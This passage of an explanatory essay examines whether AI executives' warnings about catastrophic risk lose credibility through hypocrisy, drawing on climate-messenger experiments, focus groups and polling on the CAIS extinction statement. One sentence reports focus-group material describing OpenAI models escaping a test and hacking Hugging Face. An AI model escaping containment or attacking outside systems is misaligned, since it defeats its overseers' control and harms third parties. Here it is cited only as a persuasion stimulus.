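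In a second experiment, with 1,772 participants, a researcher could regain lost credibility by reforming, and partial reform worked nearly as well as complete reform. A researcher who had installed efficient light bulbs and turned down the thermostat scored about as well as one who had always used little energy. If people judge AI companies the same way, modest steps such as Anthropic's six-week training delay might restore a good deal of trust. That would help the company, but public trust would then be a poor measure of how much a company has changed.

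### AI executives as messengers

The climate comparison has serious limits. Participants in Attari and her colleagues' study could copy the researcher by using less energy at home, whereas hardly anyone who hears Amodei's warning is in a position to stop training a frontier model. The policy result is therefore the better guide, and it suggests a small effect. But the penalty could be much larger for the executives, because their companies build the systems they warn about and could make their founders extremely rich, while a climate researcher's house adds almost nothing to global warming.

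AI executives know about frontier models partly because they build them, which may make them more credible to some listeners. A climate researcher gains no comparable expertise by wasting electricity. The participants in the climate studies also leaned liberal, and they were reacting to fictional people in short stories.

A direct test would show randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed in each group to either an executive who is still building AI, one who has stopped, or a professor with no company. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In late July 2026 the firm told separate groups of liberals and conservatives that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals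 found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Participants found the danger much more plausible. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and doesn't report how many people took part, so the comparison can't show how much the messengers mattered. It does suggest that people find an event they can picture more persuasive than an executive's warning.

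Political loyalty probably also affects the hypocrisy charge. In two experiments with 962 participants, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* found that people blamed a polluter more if he had spoken up for the climate. The extra blame was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the polluter was on the participant's own political side. London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024) describes research in which people were more likely to accuse enemies of hypocrisy and to defend allies. Someone who already dislikes Musk or Altman may therefore find the charge convincing without looking closely at the record.

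Most Americans seem to have accepted the extinction statement anyway. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% agreed with its wording and 26% disagreed. Opponents most often objected that other problems, particularly climate change, were more important. About 36% of them mentioned this, or roughly 9% of everyone surveyed.
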